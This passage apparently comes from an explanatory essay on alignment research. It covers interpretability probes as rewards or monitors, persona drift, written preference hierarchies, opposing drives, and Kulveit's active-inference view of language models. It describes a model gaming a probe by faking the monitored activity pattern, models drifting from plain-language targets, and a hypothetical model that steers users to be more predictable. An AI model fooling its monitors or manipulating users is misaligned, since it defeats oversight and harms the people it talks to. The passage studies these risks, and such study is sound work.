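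Using the probe's score as a reward is riskier. The developer wants the model to help trees grow, but training will favour anything that raises the score. The model could learn to game the probe by producing the right pattern of activity while doing nothing for trees. A probe is safer as a monitor that plays no part in training, because training then puts no pressure on the model to fool it. Even a perfect probe detects only that the model is thinking about trees, not whether its goal is to plant them or cut them down.

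Researchers have had some success with broader features of a model. *The assistant axis*, a 2026 paper by Lu and colleagues about locating and stabilising a language model's default persona, found that the persona drifts in some kinds of difficult conversation. Pihlakas and Kuriakose cite this paper and ask whether similar methods could detect a runaway like GPT-4o mini's before it shows in the model's choices. That would be valuable, but recognising drift in a persona is much easier than specifying human welfare precisely enough for a system to pursue it. Wen is more pessimistic about looking inside models at all, objecting that the methods need a lot of computing power and that the analysis is very complicated and may not scale to larger systems.

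Wen would instead have the system write its beliefs and preferences separately in ordinary language. A belief might be that rotating a pattern preserves its structure, and a preference might be that the solution should be simple. Preferences would pass down through a hierarchy of agents, with human values at the top, and people could read and correct them at every level. Wen's paper proposes experiments to test this design. A written preference is useful only if it controls what the system does, and the potato game gives one reason to doubt that it always will. The game's instructions were also in plain language, and the models could read that their variables had targets, but they sometimes moved away from those targets anyway.

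Chen and Macosko think the problem is that developers add goals so late. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a trained model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers use those predictions as rewards. Animals, by contrast, evolved many drives that oppose one another. Chen and Macosko suggest that AI systems may be hard to align with human intentions partly because they have nothing comparable. Opposing drives would probably make it harder for any single goal to dominate, as thirst limits how long an animal keeps eating. But developers would also have more formulas to get wrong, and human drives produce cruelty and addiction as well as kindness.

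The late arrival of goals also matters for Kulveit's theory, in which the brain forms its concepts partly to predict the body. A language model forms its concepts to predict text, so its concept of hunger may be very detailed, although it has never had any hunger of its own to predict.

Kulveit and colleagues nevertheless think language models resemble active inference agents in most other respects. Training corresponds to perception, since it adjusts the model to reduce its prediction errors. The model's answers correspond to actions, because people follow its plans, other software runs on its output, and some of what it writes ends up on the web. In 2023, language models mainly lacked a fast connection from actions back to perception. Developers trained a new generation only about once a year, and the effects of the previous model's answers mostly didn't reach the new one.

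Kulveit and colleagues expected commercial pressure to close this gap. Developers could train new models on text that older ones had written, fine-tune models on conversations with users, or update a model continuously as people replied to it. They predicted that a model in a tight feedback loop would become more self-aware and begin to change the world to fit its predictions, even if nobody tried to give it goals. Language models can now observe the results of their actions within a task, such as when they use software tools, but this is different from learning permanently from those results.

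The prediction that models would start changing the world is less certain. Ordinary training alters a model to fit the text it receives, but doesn't reward it for having made that text easier to predict. Letting a model's outputs affect its later inputs might therefore produce a better predictor with no tendency to influence anything. If a drive to reduce prediction error did appear, it would have no fixed expectation, such as a body temperature of 37 degrees, to give it a useful direction. The easiest way to satisfy it might be to make people more predictable.

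Researchers could test this with two copies of a model that talk to similar groups of users. One copy would learn continuously from the replies, and the other would not. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the first copy should increasingly steer its users towards answers that it can predict. Researchers would have to measure how predictable the answers are with a third model that had never interacted with the users, because the copy that learns will get better at predicting them even if it isn't influencing them.
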